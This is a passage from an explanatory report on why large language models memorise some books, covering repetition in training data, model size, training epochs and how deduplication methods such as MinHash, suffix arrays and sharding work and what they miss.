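At 128 repeats, the largest model reproduced half of the excerpts almost to the end without a wrong token, but at eight repeats it reproduced 50 tokens of only two excerpts.

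These counts don't carry over directly to commercial models. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many as in this experiment. For an excerpt to make up the same share of that dataset as one repeated 128 times did here, it would have to appear about 23,000 times:

128 × (15 trillion ÷ 83 billion) ≈ 23,000

Probably no novel appears that often. Either a model with 70 billion weights can memorise a text that makes up a much smaller share of its training data than a model with 8 billion can, or diluting the text matters less in very large datasets.

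### Larger models need fewer repeats

Other experiments support the first of these explanations. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned five versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on the same data. For each tenfold increase in size, the share of passages that a model memorised rose by a factor of about 2.5 for chat logs, 2.7 for computer code and 6.8 for web pages. The largest model also memorised 93 to 95 per cent of the passages that the smallest one did, so a bigger model mostly memorises the same passages as a smaller one, plus new ones.

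Increasing a model's size does very little to increase memorisation of a book that is hardly repeated in the training data. At a threshold of 50 per cent, coverage of *Sandman Slim* is 0.12 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.26 per cent for Pythia 12B, a model about a sixth of its size.

### Where the repeats come from

Some repeats are whole copies of a book. A pirate library may hold several files of a popular novel, such as a scan of the hardback, an e-book and an anniversary edition. Anyone can put a public-domain book on a website, which may be why four of the five books that Llama 1 65B had mostly memorised are in the public domain in the United States.

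Reviews and fan pages also repeat parts of books by quoting favourite lines, and online excerpts reproduce longer passages. *Speak, Memory* (2023), an early study of which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised, suggests that popularity leads both to more text on the web and to more memorisation. It notes that books that people review or teachers assign are more likely to appear on the open web despite copyright. School reading lists therefore influence what models memorise, because they help determine which books get flashcards and study guides.

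The number of reader ratings a book has is a rough guide to its popularity. *Memorization* (2025) describes a test of 32 books on a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned with 1,000 samples. Books with more ratings generally scored higher for word overlap between the model's output and the original text. The highest scores, out of 1, were 0.95 for *The Communist Manifesto*, 0.91 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 0.76 for *Romeo and Juliet*, all of which are widely available online.

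Sales predict memorisation less well. *RECAP* (2025) reports only a slight tendency for models to reproduce more of the books that sold more copies, and notes that differences in length may have affected the result. Millions of people can buy a novel without putting any of its text on the web, which would help explain why Llama 3.1 70B covers only 2.7 per cent of *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

Developers also repeat sources on purpose when they think the text is good. The recipe for the Pile includes 1.5 epochs of Books3 and 2.5 epochs of its Project Gutenberg books for every epoch of its main collection of web pages. Meta reported training Llama 1 for an average of about 2.2 epochs on books and about 1.1 on its largest collection of web pages.

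Extra epochs repeat every book in a collection equally, so they can't explain why a model memorises one book and not another. But they widen the absolute gap between the number of times the model trains on each. If a collection contains 20 copies of one novel and one copy of another, a second epoch takes the first novel from 20 repetitions to 40 and the second from one to two, so the gap grows from 19 to 38.

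An extra epoch may also have less effect than an extra copy. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often a small model output strings from its training data, however many copies of the string there were. By comparison, ten times as many copies led to about 1,000 times as much output. If that relationship is steady, the output grows with the cube of the number of copies:

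10³ = 1,000

2³ = 8

Doubling the copies of one text would then make the model generate it about eight times as often, compared with three times for doubling the epochs. The comparison is rough, but the difference makes sense because another copy of a novel increases its share of the training data, whereas another epoch also repeats all the competing texts.

### Could famous books just be easier to predict?

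Predictable prose is unlikely to be the main reason that models memorise popular novels more than obscure ones, although a model does need to store less about predictable text. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about three quarters of *Ulysses*, one of the most difficult novels in English, but hardly any of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

In the test of 32 books, *Memorization* reports that popularity made no difference for titles added to a book collection after Llama's training data ended. If popular books were easier to complete because of their style, the popular ones in this newer group should also have scored higher.

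However, predictability does matter when researchers compare individual passages. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, did better on some passages that occurred about 140 times than on others that occurred 160 to 200 times. The passages it did better on were mostly blank space. They also found that GPT-Neo could complete some passages that were rare in the training data, and these tended to be easy to complete.

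The newest experiments compare the two causes directly. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on a million short passages from each of six datasets, then tried to predict which passages a model would memorise. For chat logs, the best predictor combined the number of duplicates with how far a standard compression program could shrink each passage. It scored about 95 on the scale from 50 to 100, while the original model's prediction errors on the passages scored 76 to 79.

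The order was reversed for books from Project Gutenberg, where duplicates and compressibility scored 80 to 89 and the original model's prediction errors scored about 99. A passage was more likely to be memorised if the model could already predict it well, or if a single small training step greatly improved its predictions. So for books, the number of duplicates in the fine-tuning data is a useful predictor of memorisation but not the best one.

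But some passages are easy for a model partly because it has already seen them many times in training. One of the three models was a version of Pythia, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes the same collection of Gutenberg books. The researchers counted how often eight-token strings from each passage occurred in the Pile. For passages that were already easy for Pythia before fine-tuning, the median total was about 35,000, compared with fewer than 120 for the others.

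Repetition also made a difference among equally easy passages. The researchers matched passages that Pythia memorised with passages that it found about as easy to learn but didn't memorise. Among the book passages that it learned fastest, the eight-token strings in the memorised ones occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data a median of about 1,400 times, compared with 23 times for those it didn't memorise. All of this concerns fine-tuning on short passages, and at most 0.16 per cent of the book passages were memorised. Generalising to whole novels in a model's first phase of training would be risky.

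### Position and timing

Developers cut long texts into pieces that fit the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. Xu and colleagues found that memorisation depended heavily on where a passage fell within the window. The models recited best when the prompt came from the very start of the window, and much worse when it began even slightly later.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated text and tested the models on what followed. They scored how similar the output was to the original on a scale where unrelated texts get about 0.18 and identical texts get 1. For excerpts repeated 128 times, the 8-billion-weight model's score fell from 0.965 to 0.181.

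The model had still learned a lot about the displaced text. After 128 repeats, encoding the text took about 1.9 bits per token, compared with 6.4 after one, but that is too many for the model to recite it. When the excerpt came at the start of the window, encoding it took only about 0.02 bits per token.

Llama 3.1 70B has memorised *1984* throughout. If position always mattered as much as it did in the experiment, the model could recite only scattered parts of the novel, because a novel fills many windows. Position may have mattered more in the experiment because each excerpt was in the same position every time. In ordinary training data, different copies of a novel may follow different amounts of text, so a passage in the middle of one window could fall near the start of another. The *Hubble* models also memorised passages that the researchers had inserted at varying positions, although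 a marker separated each passage from the text before it.

Batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights, had a smaller effect. Xu and colleagues tried batches of 0.5 million to 2 million tokens and found more memorisation with larger ones. For text the models had trained on many times, the difference was as much as 90 tokens in a 500-token continuation.

Models can also forget text they saw early in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting the same passages only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies evenly. But *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia models do much of their memorising early in training. The two findings are compatible if early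 memorisation lasts only when the text is repeated later. That would be a further reason why a book with many copies scattered through the data is more likely to be memorised than a book with one.

Position, timing and batch size don't favour famous books by themselves. If a developer shuffles a collection and trains on it in the usual way, these factors affect *1984* and *Sandman Slim* alike. They would matter more if the developer saved selected books for the end of training.

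### Whole copies or quotations?

Quotations on web pages can explain why many models memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, but not why Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of the novel after a long prompt. That model probably learned from both whole copies and quotations. The quotations would have given it extra copies of the famous regions, which may be why a short prompt is enough to reproduce them but not the rest of the novel.

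Where a quotation starts and stops could help to tell the two sources apart, because websites tend to cut a famous quotation in the same places. If a model continues correctly into the ordinary paragraph that follows, it has probably trained on a longer piece of the book. If the probability of the right words drops sharply where the quotation usually stops, quotations alone could explain what it memorised. An unusual misprint or scanning error in the output would be stronger evidence, because it could identify a particular copy.

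When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often a passage repeats, as Carlini and colleagues did with the Pile. They can't do this for commercial chatbots, and no commercial developer appears to publish how often its models trained on a given book. Meta's figure for Llama 1 is an average for whole collections and excludes excerpts on web pages.

Without such counts, even the differences between Meta's own models are hard to explain. Llama 3.1 70B is only slightly larger than Llama 1 65B, but coverage of the first Harry Potter book rose from 34.8 per cent in the older model to 96.3 per cent in the newer one. Llama 3.1 also trained on far more text. If the number of copies of each book had stayed the same, their share of the data would have shrunk, and the *Hubble* results suggest that the model should then have memorised less. Meta may have used more copies or more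 epochs, or trained on books later in the process, but we can't tell which from the published results.

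## What do deduplication pipelines remove from book data, and what do they miss?

Deduplication pipelines reliably remove identical or nearly identical copies of a whole book. They often miss badly scanned copies, and pipelines that compare only whole documents also miss chapters and quotations that appear in other documents. A developer can therefore deduplicate its books and still train a model on the same passages many times.

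### Hashing whole documents

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always produce the same number, and different texts almost always produce different ones. A program records each document's number and drops any document whose number it has already recorded. This is fast because the program never compares two novels word by word. But changing one comma changes the number, so the program keeps a second edition of the same book.

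Some developers hash smaller pieces of text, but this can still miss duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) examined two web datasets deduplicated this way. C4's developers had hashed every paragraph and removed repeats, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times. RealNews's developers had hashed the first 100 characters of each news article, and 13.6 per cent of the articles still had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dataset.

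Many of the duplicate news stories differed only in formatting, such as the dateline at the start. A hash of the opening characters would also fail to match two editions of a novel with different title pages.

### MinHash

MinHash, a widely used method for finding near-duplicates, measures how many phrases two documents share. A program first cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few words, known as shingles. With five-word shingles, "It is a truth universally acknowledged" gives "It is a truth universally" and "is a truth universally acknowledged". The similarity of documents A and B is their Jaccard index, which is the number of different shingles that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either:

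J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If each document has 100 shingles and they share 80, there are 120 different shingles altogether, and J is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67.

Computing J for every pair of documents in a large dataset would take far too long, so the program uses a shortcut:

1. It applies a hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest number.
2. It repeats this with other hash functions. With 112 functions, each document gets a list of 112 numbers.
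3. It divides the list into b bands of r numbers each, such as 14 bands of 8.
4. It treats two documents as a possible match if they have the same numbers throughout at least one band.

The first step works because every shingle in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number. The documents get the same smallest number only if the shingle that produces it occurs in both, and the chance of that is J. All the numbers in a band therefore agree with probability Jʳ, and the chance that at least one band matches is

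P(match) = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 14 bands of 8 numbers each, two documents match about 92 per cent of the time if J is 0.8, but only 5 per cent of the time if J is 0.5. Putting more numbers in each band makes the test stricter, and adding bands makes it more lenient.

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hashes. They then compared each possible match directly, and confirmed it only if the number of edits needed to turn one document into the other was less than 20 per cent of the longer document's length. They grouped the matching documents into clusters. Most clusters in C4 were pairs, but the largest contained 250,933 documents.

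### Suffix arrays

Somebody who posts one chapter of a novel on a website has copied several thousand words of it, but the post isn't a near-duplicate of the novel. To find copies like this, a program has to look for repeated spans inside documents. Lee and colleagues did so with a suffix array, which works as follows:

1. The program joins all the documents into one enormous string.
2. It lists every suffix of that string. A suffix here is everything from a given position to the very end, not the 50 tokens that a model has to complete in a memorisation test.
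3. It sorts the suffixes alphabetically, which puts passages that begin with the same words next to each other.
4. It goes through the list once and marks any opening of at least 50 tokens that two neighbours share.
5. It deletes the shared span from one of the documents and keeps the rest.

For example, the suffixes of "banana" in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word.

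Lee and colleagues found that 7.2 per cent of the tokens in C4 and 19.4 per cent of those in RealNews belonged to a repeated span of 50 tokens or more. Searching for these exact repeats finds much of the same text as MinHash, but 23 per cent of the documents that MinHash removed from C4 contained no exact 50-token match with another document.

Developers use different deduplication methods. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists MinHash or something similar among the methods used on the training data for GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, and on the public dataset SlimPajama. Developers used both MinHash and suffix arrays on two other public datasets, RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400, but removed only exact repeats of documents and paragraphs from a third, Dolma.

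### Embeddings and library scans

A fourth method compares meanings instead of words. A language model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then removes documents whose embeddings are closer than a set threshold. This could match two translations of the same novel, which MinHash would probably miss because they share few five-word phrases. But a loose threshold might also match two different novels from the same series.

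Library collections are especially prone to duplicates because libraries often hold several editions of a book and scan them all. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library's collections. The dataset's creators counted two editions as duplicates if their text was nearly identical, but tried not to match versions with clear additions. They used Simhash, which gives similar texts similar short fingerprints, and ruled out matches between volumes that were in different languages or differed in length by 15 per cent or more. The method would therefore never match a novel with one of its chapters.

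The creators left the duplicates in the dataset because users with different purposes may want to remove different things. AI developers who download it therefore have to deduplicate it themselves. *Institutional Books* (2026) offers an open-source pipeline for cleaning and deduplicating scanned text.

### Five copies of one novel

Suppose a collection contains a clean copy of a 77,000-word, seventeen-chapter novel and a scan of the same novel in which software has misread one word in 20. The pipeline uses MinHash with five-word shingles and 14 bands of 8 hashes.

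A shingle in the scan matches the clean copy only if all five of its words are right. If the errors fall at random, the share of matching shingles is

0.95⁵ = 0.774

The two texts have about the same number of shingles, so for every 100 in the clean copy there are about 77 that occur in both and 123 that occur in either:

J = 0.774 ÷ (2 − 0.774) = 0.63

P(match) = 1 − (1 − 0.63⁸)¹⁴ = 30 per cent

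The table compares this scan and four other texts with the clean copy. The last column shows how much of the second text suffix-array deduplication would remove if it deleted exact matches of 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

| Second text | Same document hash? | Jaccard index | Chance that MinHash catches it | Share removed with a suffix array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | yes | 1 | 100 per cent | all |
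| Edition with 1 word in 100 changed | no | 0.91 | over 99.9 per cent | about 94 per cent |
| Scan with 1 word in 20 wrong | no | 0.63 | about 30 per cent | about 42 per cent |
| One chapter posted alone | no | 0.06 | about 2 in a billion | all |
| Page of short quotations | no | under 0.01 | practically zero | only quotations of 50 tokens or more |

MinHash handles the scan badly because each wrong word changes five shingles. A human reader would recognise the novel at once, since 95 per cent of the words are right, but the stricter settings that Lee and colleagues used would catch it only about 4 per cent of the time. Two scans of this quality with different errors have an even lower Jaccard index, 0.43, and the example pipeline would match them about 1.5 per cent of the time.

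Lowering the threshold would help catch the scan but not the chapter. To match a chapter with its novel, the program would have to accept a Jaccard index of 0.06, and it would then also match many documents that only quote the same source at length. Deduplication with a suffix array removes the chapter easily but leaves more than half of the scan, in fragments. A developer has to combine methods to remove both, and most short quotations still remain.

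### The effect on memorised output

Lee and colleagues also tested whether deduplication reduces memorisation. They trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token spans. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens with no prompt. The researchers counted an output token as memorised if it was part of a 50-token string that also occurred in the training data. The table shows the percentage of memorised tokens.

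| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926 | 1.571 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| Repeated spans removed | 0.138 | 0.168 |

After one epoch of training, removing near-duplicates cut memorised output to about a tenth, and removing repeated spans cut it to about a fourteenth. The models trained on deduplicated data also predicted new text at least as well overall.

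This result concerns web pages. Much of the repeated text in C4 came from automatically generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates, and some of it occurred thousands of times. A novel probably has far fewer copies in a dataset, so removing them eliminates much less repetition.

Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of various C4 documents. When a document had duplicates in the original data, the model trained on that data closely matched the true continuation over 40 per cent of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated data still copied these documents more often than documents that had never had duplicates. The researchers suggest that removing memorisation entirely may take stricter deduplication.

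### Altered copies still add to memorisation

Models learn a text from altered copies as well as exact ones, so deduplication falls short when it misses the altered ones. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation compared with an exact one.

Researchers created artificial passages of 100 tokens and added each one to a model's training data along with several altered copies. They then tested how well the model's output probabilities distinguished these passages from similar ones it had not trained on. They repeated the training with exact copies to find out how many would give the same result. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

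The researchers tested four models with about 1 to 3 billion weights. When they replaced 10 of the 100 tokens at random, each altered copy counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one, depending on the model. Replacing half the tokens lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19. Inserting tokens had less effect than replacing them, and a copy with one random token added after every 20 still counted as 0.83. Reordering tokens had more effect, and a copy in which 10 per cent of token pairs had swapped order counted as only 0.53.

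Paraphrases had a smaller effect. The researchers had three chatbots reword the passages, and the reworded copies counted as 0.13 to 0.34, with higher figures when more of the original phrases remained. So these models memorised mainly the words rather than the meaning. Using embeddings to remove plot summaries and retellings would therefore probably do little to prevent recitation.

A scan with one word in 20 wrong is less damaged than a passage with 10 per cent of its tokens replaced, so it should count as at least 0.6 of a clean copy. Suppose the collection contains the clean novel and twenty such scans, each with different errors. On average, MinHash removes six scans because they match the clean copy, and two or three more because they match other scans. The remaining eleven or so would add as much memorisation as six or seven exact copies. This estimate assumes that models memorise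 novels as they do the artificial passages, and that large models memorise like small ones.

In the 2024 version of the study, which is closer to the case of a book, Shilov and colleagues hid artificial sequences in 100 novels and other books from Project Gutenberg, with ten versions of each sequence per book. They then trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books for one epoch. Their score for identifying the sequences was 0.90 when all ten versions were identical, 0.87 when four tokens in 100 differed, and 0.59 with a single copy. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Spreading the four changes evenly kept most versions from sharing 50 tokens in a row, so a suffix array would have missed them.

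### What remains in a deduplicated dataset

Altered copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose creators had used MinHash to remove documents that had a Jaccard index above 0.8 with another document. This removed almost half of the original data, but more than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times each, because documents can share a passage without being near-duplicates overall.

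The researchers picked 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times, searched 5% of the dataset for altered versions, and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 altered versions that differed from it by at most 14 edits. The researchers estimated that if a developer also removed every exact match of 50 tokens, about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each sequence would remain, and about 6,000 within 30 edits.

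These estimates are for text that the researchers chose because it was heavily repeated. One example is a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow the same template with a different name in each. The counts show that a dataset can lose half its bytes to deduplication and still keep thousands of copies of a passage, but they don't show how many copies of a typical novel survive.

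Altered copies also complicate earlier research on repetition. In the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-Neo, nearly 30 per cent of repeated sequences had at least one altered copy, with no more than four tokens changed. Ten per cent of repeated sequences had as many altered copies as exact ones. This supports Carlini's warning that counts of exact copies can be far too low.

### Deleting a text and training again

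A more direct way to find out what deduplication misses is to delete a text from the training data, train a new model, and check whether the new model can still complete it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion weights. (This is not the team behind *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.)

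The researchers first trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then collected 50-token sequences for which the model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the other 25 exactly. The version with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000 of these. The researchers deleted the sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

When only exact copies of the 50-token sequences were deleted, the new model could still complete up to 40 per cent of them. A search of the training data for text similar to a random few of these found that the deletion had missed a near-duplicate of each.

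The researchers then tried stricter rules, which deleted any 50-token stretch of the data that shared a shorter run of tokens, or n-gram, with one of the sequences. The strictest rule required an overlap of only five tokens. The new model could still complete about 1 per cent of the sequences, but most of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had invented a creative text that happened to match the original.

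Sufficiently thorough deletion stops a model from reciting ordinary prose, at least at this scale. But applying the five-token rule to a novel would also destroy a great deal of other text, because a phrase such as "at the end of the" occurs in most novels and on millions of web pages, and the rule would delete the words around it every time.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, got a cleaner result with email addresses. They inserted real addresses, each only once, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on it. Some addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model had trained on other text containing the same names. For example, training on one John's address might make another John's extractable.

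The researchers found 177 such cases. For each one, they went back to the last saved version of the model from which the address could not yet be extracted. They removed text containing the same names from the next batch of training data and trained the model on the rest. All but 10 of the addresses were no longer memorised.

That is a success rate of 94 per cent, but it may overstate the effect of removing the names. In a smaller test with four addresses, the researchers replaced the batch with fresh data, and the addresses became extractable in only about 36 per cent of trials. Some of the 167 might therefore have disappeared after any change to the data.

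The two studies' findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of text. An email address is short, and a rule based on the names in it can find nearly all the text that overlaps with it. A 50-token passage can recur with small changes in many places, and a rule that looks only for exact copies misses most of those. A novel is more like the 50-token passage. Borkar and colleagues also removed text from one late batch rather than from the whole dataset, so their experiment did not test ordinary deduplication.

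### Can quotations add up to a book?

Even if a pipeline removes every whole copy of a novel, a model might conceivably piece the text together from thousands of remaining quotations. Liu and colleagues ran a related experiment on models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a newspaper article, that the models had almost certainly not trained on. They made 2,000 damaged versions of each text and fine-tuned the models on those versions.

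Even the smallest model learned to reproduce the original from damaged versions of the whole text, each with half of its tokens replaced at random. It could do this because each version had different tokens replaced, so the model could learn every part of the text from the versions that kept it.

The models did much worse when each version contained only a piece of the text surrounded by random tokens. They mostly failed with 25-token pieces, and only some succeeded with 100-token pieces. Short quotations therefore seem much less dangerous than damaged whole copies. But the experiment was artificial, and real quotations usually come with a title or a character's name that might help a model connect them.

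### Llama 1 as a test case

When a model can recite a book, people sometimes infer that its developer did not deduplicate the training data. Meta's Llama 1 is a good test of that inference because Meta published how it prepared the training data, and other researchers have measured what the model memorised.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta combined Books3 with books from Project Gutenberg and removed books with more than 90 per cent content overlap. Yet Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 65B memorised about a third of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and most of *1984*. Much of the Harry Potter text is hard to extract, however. Passages that the model would reproduce at least one time in ten cover only 15.0 per cent of the book, and those it would reproduce at least half the time cover 4.4 per cent.

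The inference fails for Llama 1, but the deduplication had several gaps. For instance, Meta didn't specify in the paper how it calculated overlap. The scan with one word in 20 wrong shares about 77 per cent of its five-word shingles with the clean copy, so Meta would have kept it if it counted shingles. If Meta counted matching words, the overlap would be 95 per cent and it would have removed the scan.

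Comparing whole books also misses repeated chapters. Cooper and colleagues note that the Books3 file of the first Harry Potter novel ends with the opening chapter of the second. Books3 also includes the second novel, so it contains that chapter at least twice. The two files overlap by far less than 90 per cent, so Meta's rule would have kept both.

Copies of book text outside the book collection are a bigger gap. Meta removed repeated lines from its main collection of web pages and repeated files from its code, but the paper describes no step that compared the books with the web pages. Without one, a book excerpt on a fan site would have stayed in the data. Two of Meta's collections also came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so some pages may have been in the data twice.

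Meta prepared the training data for Llama 1 13B and Llama 1 65B in the same way, yet the smaller model memorised only about a seventeenth as much of the first Harry Potter book. Model size and length of training also affect how much a model can recite, so that amount is a poor measure of how well its developer deduplicated the data.

### Extra epochs bring repetition back

After removing duplicate books, Meta trained the larger Llama 1 models on the remaining ones for an average of 2.23 epochs. It trained the 7B and 13B models on the same mix of sources, but for 1.0 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, which gives about 1.6 epochs of books.

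Training for extra epochs can cancel out the removal of a few copies. If a collection holds two copies of a novel and the developer deletes one but trains for two epochs, the model still trains on the novel twice, as it would have in one epoch on the original collection. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that an extra epoch may still have less effect than an extra copy.

Training for two epochs restores very little of the repetition that deduplication removes from text with thousands of copies. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the second epoch raised memorised output by about 40 per cent for the model trained without near-duplicates and by about 22 per cent for the model trained without repeated spans. Both still produced far less memorised text than the model trained on the original data.

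Training for more than one epoch also repeats any duplicates the pipeline missed. If a clean copy of a novel and eleven poor scans survive deduplication, a model trained for 2.23 epochs processes the novel about 27 times.

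## What does deduplication do to the text that is kept?

Removing an extra copy of a whole book leaves the remaining copy intact, but removing repeated spans leaves gaps in the texts that contained them. Developers have mostly studied these gaps in web pages. Cutting repeated text raised models' scores on short tests in some experiments and lowered them in others. Hardly anyone has measured whether models trained on cut text can still quote accurately or follow a long story.

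### Forty holes in a novel

Suppose a novel of 100,000 tokens contains forty passages of 80 tokens each that reviews and fan pages also quote. A program that removes repeated spans of 50 tokens or more, for example with a suffix array, will find all forty. If it cuts them from the novel instead of the web pages, the novel loses only a small part of its text:

40 × 80 ÷ 100,000 = 3.2 per cent

But the cuts break the novel in forty places. At each break, the text jumps ahead by 80 tokens, perhaps mid-sentence. Each 4,096-token stretch that a model processes would contain one or two breaks on average. The missing passages are also the ones that readers quote most.

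Lee and colleagues' method counts a shared quotation as a duplicate by design. They reasoned that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote the same source.

A second edition loses far more. Suppose the novel has 75,000 words and a new edition changes one word in 100 at random. If each word changes with probability p, the share of words in unchanged runs of at least n words is

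share = (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − p + np)

Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so

0.99³⁷ × (0.99 + 0.37) = 94 per cent

(With one *token* in 100 changed, the figure is about 90 per cent.) The program would delete all but about 4,700 words of the new edition, leaving about 520 fragments, most of them a single changed word. If the publisher had Americanised the spelling, the model would train on isolated words such as "color" and "gray".

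Developers can prevent this by removing whole duplicate documents first. MinHash would almost certainly match the two editions and drop one of them, so the program that cuts repeated spans would never compare them. But MinHash often fails to match a poor scan to a clean copy. If that program then deletes every occurrence of a repeated span, the clean copy loses about as much text as the scan.

### What developers cut from web pages

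C4's developers removed repeated text from a web crawl of April 2019. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), they kept one copy of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once. Lee and colleagues describe the unit as a paragraph. If twenty blogs quote the same three sentences of a speech, nineteen of them are left with a gap where the quotation was.

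Other cleaning rules also left gaps in C4's text, so a gap is not always the result of deduplication. The developers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. This would remove many lines of poetry, or a reply such as "Not yet." in a printed conversation.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) compares cutting repeated spans of at least 50 tokens, masking them, and dropping the whole page. Masking leaves the words in place but excludes the model's errors on them from the training signal, so training doesn't push the model towards repeating them. The researchers trained models with about 1 billion weights on 30 billion tokens each. The table shows average scores on three tests, out of 100.

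| Treatment of repeated spans | Without MinHash | After MinHash |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 43.51 | 46.57 |
| Mask them | 45.84 | 46.28 |
| Cut them out | 47.24 | 47.11 |
| Drop pages that are more than 20 per cent repeated | 47.97 | 47.25 |
| Drop every page that contains one | 47.77 | 47.86 |

Masking keeps the text whole, so it should have scored higher than cutting if the holes left by cutting did serious damage. It scored lower, though perhaps because the model learns nothing directly from the masked tokens and so gets less training. Dropping pages scored slightly higher than cutting, which could mean that holes do some harm or that pages with repeated text tend to be worse anyway. The scores are close, and Penedo and colleagues say in their main text that neither masking nor dropping made a significant difference. They chose cutting because dropping pages would have left them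 short of their target of 5 trillion tokens.

The researchers acknowledge that cutting repeated spans can remove text from the middle of a sentence. Their program also deleted every copy of a repeated span, whereas MinHash keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates. In one of their published examples, an article about web design introduces a quotation from Google's guidelines to support its findings. Another page contains the same quotation, so the program would delete it from both pages and leave the article's introduction to it in place.

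RefinedWeb contains only web pages, but the researchers also tried their methods on the Pile, which includes Books3. They loosened some filters that would otherwise have removed books and code. Deduplication alone removed 45 per cent of the Pile and raised the average score on a set of short tests from 53.4 to 54.5. This comes closest to testing span removal on books, but it doesn't separate the effect on books from the effect on the rest of the Pile.

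Penedo and colleagues also discuss the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained both on the original Pile and on a version deduplicated with MinHash. The two sets scored about the same. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that the most common duplicates on the web, such as spam, do more harm than duplicates in carefully chosen sources.

Meta cut repeated lines from the web pages it used for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta first removed repeated web addresses and near-duplicate documents, then divided the pages into groups of 30 million and removed lines that appeared more than six times in a group. Its researchers inspected the results and found that removing these lines took out good text as well as menus and cookie warnings. They kept the step because it led to "strong improvements" in their tests, though they don't give the scores.

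The rule still allows a lot of repetition. Three billion pages would fill 100 groups, so a line could occur 600 times without crossing the limit. Meta describes the rule in its discussion of web data and says only that it applied "several" deduplication methods to each source, so it is unclear whether it cut lines from books. For Llama 1, it removed whole books that overlapped with others, which would have left the remaining books intact.

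Meta modelled its line rule on the one in *CCNet* (2019), which removes repeated paragraphs. These made up 70 per cent of the text in the web crawls that CCNet processed. That much repetition helps explain why developers accept some damage to good pages.

### The most-quoted passages go first

Searching an entire web dataset for repeated spans of text takes too much computing power, so developers usually split it into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI removed exact copies of documents, then near-duplicates. It then split the remaining 9.8 billion documents into 56 shards and removed repeated spans from each.

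Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out what sharding does to a repeated passage. They assume that documents go into shards at random and that the program deletes a passage wherever it finds two or more copies in the same shard. A copy then survives only if it is alone in its shard. With C copies and N shards, the expected number of survivors is

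survivors = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

The table applies this formula to 56 shards, as in Olmo 3, and to 100, the number of parts that Penedo and colleagues used.

| Copies before | Expected survivors, 56 shards | Expected survivors, 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 17 | 37 |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.04 |

Deduplication leaves most copies of a passage that appears in ten places but removes every copy of one that appears in 1,000. The figures for 56 shards apply to Olmo 3 only if its deduplication program also deletes every copy of a repeated passage within a shard.

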